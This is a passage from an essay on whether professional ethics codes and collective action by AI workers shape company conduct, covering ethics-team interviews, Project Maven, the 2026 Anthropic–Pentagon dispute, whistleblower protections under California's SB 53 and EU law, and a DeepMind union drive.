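Their example is an app that tracks its users' location. Suppose a team is building one to show anti-doping inspectors where athletes are, and has to decide how often it should record a position. The first draft records one every minute and stores the data unencrypted. Encrypting the data and limiting access to the inspectors gives the athletes more privacy without making the inspectors' work harder, so the team should obviously do it, and any professional code would support it. After a few such improvements, the team reaches what economists call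 the efficiency frontier, where more of one value means less of the other. Recording every minute makes it hard to dodge a test but exposes an athlete's whole private life, while recording once a day protects the athlete but leaves large gaps in the record.

The code supports both choices. People might accept close tracking of professional athletes for the sake of clean sport but would be appalled by the same tracking in a navigation app for holidaymakers. The right choice depends on the app's purpose, which the code doesn't address. Gogoll and colleagues expect developers here to pick whichever value is cheapest to implement, follow their gut feeling, or leave ethics until the product is nearly finished. The ACM concedes part of the point, describing its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

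Gogoll and colleagues would rather have development teams deliberate as they work. A team would first identify the values at stake, then examine them, for example by asking whether it would want the same feature in every similar product, and finally build the result into the design. This proposal would need the kind of test that the ACM code has had, and teams would need to be given time to deliberate.

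The code may not settle some of the dilemmas, which may explain part of the null result, because McNamara and colleagues preferred forum dilemmas on which participants in a pilot study had disagreed. This does not explain the Dieselgate answers, since the ACM code puts the public good first and no respectable value supports rigging an emissions test. The two-fifths of professionals who would build the software anyway may have assumed that a lead developer does what the company wants.

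### Ethics workers inside technology companies

Interviews can show what companies want and how they convey it to staff. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former members of responsible AI teams, whose job is to bring ethics into product development, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. A sample like this can't show how common a problem is, and it may leave out the most contented and most frightened staff.

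Hardly anyone in these companies opposed ethics. Product teams were mostly agreeable, and one interviewee described colleagues as happy to help. But the ethics workers seldom had the authority to require anything, so they relied on persuasion. One worker very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", offering instead to help teams make a better product. Ali and colleagues describe three obstacles.

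Product launches took priority. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for checks. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the release.

The second obstacle was metrics. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics had no comparable number. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find proof that a feature's harms would cost more money than restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85. Often there was no answer, so even engineers who were willing to comply ran into the same problem of underdetermination.

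Frequent reorganisations were the third obstacle, because persuasion depends on knowing people and companies kept moving them. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried.

Raising a concern was a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. A few companies had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development, with a committee to review sensitive uses. Interviewees usually liked this because it no longer relied entirely on someone being brave enough to object.

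Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes what can happen to someone who objects. A designer at a large software company learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families, and drafted a letter with a co-worker opposing work for the client. A senior executive essentially answered "do your job", and management then hired an outside contractor to do the work. The designer avoided taking part, but the client still got its software, much as Strümke and colleagues' social dilemma predicts.

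### Surveys and interviews since 2025

A more recent review of half a decade of empirical studies, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), suggests that awareness of AI ethics has risen among practitioners across levels of experience. In the United States and Britain, practitioners often first met the subject through company policies and public discussion. Europeans were consistently more aware and frequently mentioned EU regulation, and the government's AI ethics principles influenced practitioners in Australia. Employers and governments seem to be doing much of the teaching that Gotterbarn and Kreps hope professional codes will do.

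*The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), which tried out an ethics tool with practitioners, reports, as earlier studies did, that practitioners think AI ethics matters but leave it out of what they do at work. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports a gap between the guidance on involving affected people and what companies do, based on an anonymous online survey of commercial AI practitioners and follow-up interviews. Its participants were recruited through social media and a paid research platform, and the interviewees volunteered from the survey, so they may well be more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

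In the ACM experiment, 100 of 105 professionals thought that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, and the product teams described in Ali and colleagues' interviews were just as well disposed towards it. These people had goodwill, but the interviews suggest that they lacked time, authority and protection, none of which a code can supply by itself.

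Neither study followed engineers over several years or compared those who could lose their right to practise with those who couldn't. Kaptein and Schwartz recommend measuring conduct at several companies before and after they introduce a code, and researchers could do the same for a professional code if a country began to license AI engineers. Neither study examined the use of norms that Gasser and Schmitt find most promising, in which a court or an auditor applies the profession's standard to an engineer. That could work even if the engineer had never read the code.

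## What happened when AI workers acted on their norms

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Ethics staff who must persuade one product team at a time seldom get far, but a whole workforce can pressure management directly. Google's employees did so in 2018 after news broke in March that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 of them signed an open letter against it in April. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) gives the figure as 5,000 in May, presumably because people kept signing. Several employees resigned, about a dozen according to press accounts at the time. Management at first stood by the contract but announced in June that it would not renew it.

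The same month, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

The Maven protest is good evidence that workers' norms can change company policy, but it had less effect on the Pentagon. Beatrice Nolan reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Companies therefore face the same social dilemma as engineers.

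Such a change may not last. Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the deal leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). This time management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. In 2018 employees had got their norm into the company's AI principles, but management could rewrite those principles without asking anyone.

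The signatories of the Maven letter wrote as employees with a view about what their employer should be. They said Google should not be in the business of war and appealed to the company's stated values, not to the ACM code or any other professional code. Microsoft staff who opposed their company's JEDI bid that autumn appealed to personal conscience, asking tech workers everywhere to "act according to your principles".

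### Shared culture and scarce talent

Belfield's survey of activism by AI researchers and engineers from 2013 to 2019 includes other successes besides Maven. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre they believed was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott was closer to professional discipline than Maven was, because the researchers were holding colleagues elsewhere to a common standard and threatening to stop working with them.

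Belfield offers two explanations for the successes. The first is a strong shared culture. AI researchers formed an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on how their subject works, what counts as evidence and what policies they want. They attended the same few conferences and published on the same websites, many of which they ran themselves. They could therefore present a united position before governments and companies had made up their minds.

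The other explanation is bargaining power, meaning the ability to cause the other side losses if it doesn't agree, and to bear one's own. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 people to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. An engineer who resigned could find another well-paid job more easily than the company could find another engineer. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

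Only the shared culture has much to do with professional norms, because engineers who are hard to replace can win a dispute about pay as readily as one about drones. The culture helps explain what they asked for in 2018, while the labour market helps explain why management agreed. Their norms should therefore lose influence if engineers become easier to replace, even if they hold those norms just as strongly. Belfield saw this possibility, as he expected universities to train more specialists, although demand might grow just as fast. He also doubted that a much larger community would stay as cohesive.

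In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) argues that worker activism now succeeds less often. Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153 between the late 1980s and March 2025. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and have since declined. Many had nothing to do with AI. Pay, benefits and employment status accounted for 28 per cent, while opposition to war and support for Palestinians made up 14 per cent. The figures count reported actions, not successes, and newspapers may have lost interest. The claim about success rests on a comparison with a few early victories, and Abdalla is also an advocate who wants the movement to develop a more radical wing. Still, the two causes the paper gives are plausible.

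The first is retaliation, which makes protest riskier. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note, for instance, that Amazon fired two employees in 2020 after they publicly criticised its warehouse conditions and environmental record.

The other is a contract clause that prevents a company from cancelling a deal because of pressure from its workers. In 2018 Google could let Maven lapse and lose only the business. A company bound by such a clause would have to break its contract to satisfy its staff and could also face a claim for damages, so the staff would have to threaten it with something worse. Google's 2026 agreement similarly limits what employees can win. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

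A former employee who had resigned over Maven gave Nolan further reasons. Layoffs have weakened tech workers, and companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. After Maven, Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had named mailing lists and chat rooms among the structures that made organising possible. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the 2026 deal.

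Resignation may never have been as powerful as Hassabis suggested. Abdalla asked current and former Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare possible actions. They rated quitting the second-riskiest kind of action but placed it in the lower half for impact. Only five people completed the whole exercise, so the evidence is limited.

### Three grounds for a say

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined 25 collective actions over AI between 2013 and 2020, drawn mostly from English-language news. They found three grounds on which workers claim a say in how AI is governed.

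- Subjection means that the system harms the workers themselves. In 2020, British Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands over the company's use of algorithms to fire drivers.
- Control over the product of one's labour means that people who build something should have a say in its use. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan put the Maven letter under this heading.
- Proximate knowledge means that workers understand a system better than outsiders because they spend their days with it. In 1986, a group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, including fourteen AT&T employees, wrote to President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would be too error-prone to rely on.

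Proximate knowledge is the ground closest to professional authority. A doctor's opinion on a drug carries weight because of what doctors know, whereas an Uber driver needs no expertise to object to being fired by a program. In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list of 25 actions, control over the product of one's labour appears in 15, subjection in 11 and proximate knowledge in 8, with some actions involving more than one. Proximate knowledge was the sole ground only once, when about 600 researchers asked a publisher to withdraw a paper on predicting criminality from photographs of faces. Most AI workers who acted together therefore made a claim that any worker, professional or not, could make.

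The departure of Timnit Gebru from Google in December 2020 involved a more recognisably professional norm, the freedom to publish research. Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or take her name off it, according to *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022). Google said that the paper fell below its standard for publication and that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said that the company was stifling criticism and had fired her. Nearly 2,700 people inside and outside Google signed a letter demanding an explanation, and her team asked for her to be reinstated, but she did not return. Researchers widely shared the norm, but Google made the final decision on what its staff could publish.

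### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Employees of competing AI companies acted together in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contracts and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign firms.

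More than 100 of Google's AI staff asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to adopt the same two limits, The Decoder reported. Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of both companies to refuse these uses too. The letter had more than 200 signatures in late February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). When about 450 people had signed, almost 400 of them were from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By 10 March, the letter had nearly 900 signatures.

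On 9 March, Dean and 36 other employees of the two companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They signed in a personal capacity but described themselves as "engineers, researchers, scientists, and other professionals", according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They accused the government of misusing its power and defended Anthropic's two limits as a response to real dangers. They also argued that "in the absence of public law" the restrictions developers place on their systems are a vital safeguard (quoted in Zeff 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). Employees of both companies filed a similar brief with an appeals court in April.

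Of all these cases, the briefs come closest to what Gasser and Schmitt hoped for. People with different employers drew on their expertise to put a common standard before a court. The standard is arguably a professional norm, although press accounts of the briefs mention no code of ethics. But it concerns what companies should allow their customers to do, so a court could not easily use it to judge an individual engineer's conduct.

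The courts have not adopted the standard so far. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation two to one, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Neither court based its decision on what AI engineers consider safe, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of both, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October, former security officials and Catholic theologians were among those urging the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

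The protests had little effect on the employers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. After staff objected and customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The employees may have contributed to that, but nobody can separate their influence from the customers'. Google signed a deal despite the protests, on terms that legal experts told Nolan were weaker than OpenAI's.

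Some employees resigned, in what look like acts of personal conscience. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left because surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the engineer Sofia Liguori quit Google DeepMind in protest at military contracts.

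Before leaving DeepMind, the research scientist Alex Turner tried something more like the process Gasser and Schmitt describe. Turner drafted a detailed framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts, ready for an institution to adopt, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Google never evaluated the framework, and the leading researchers Turner approached at a conference on safe and ethical AI did not take a public stand. No professional association could make the framework binding on AI developers.

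In July, a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). The petition suggests that they didn't expect their own norms to be enough either.

### Legal backing for people who speak up

The law can make a norm safer to follow. The ACM code tells computing professionals to report signs of risk, but a member who does so may break a confidentiality agreement with an employer. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts.

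California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has addressed part of this problem since 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of these models to punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or to prevent them from doing so by contract. The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to disclosures to the press. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, for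 example through help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The part about danger matters most for professional norms, because the employee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law. In court, a judge would have to decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable, and could well ask what competent safety engineers regard as dangerous. That would directly use the "reservoir" of norms. But the provision doesn't protect an engineer who reports a discriminatory hiring tool, because it doesn't cover that kind of harm.

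The EU protects more people, but only for reporting breaches of law, so an engineer who thinks a product is lawful but wrong is not protected. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered infringements of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learned of an infringement through their work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can report within the company or directly to the authorities, and may go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time.

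Neither law would have done much to protect the people who protested against Maven or the 2026 contracts. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both laws also protect people for reporting a problem but not for refusing to do the work.

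Staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to obtain a right of refusal as employees, using labour law. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind responded that it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want a collective agreement that would let employees decline certain projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that automates killing. Such an agreement would protect the engineer who refuses, though DeepMind could still give the work to someone else. Management could not delete it as easily as Google deleted its weapons pledge, because changing it would normally require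 the union's consent. At the beginning of December, staff had not yet voted.
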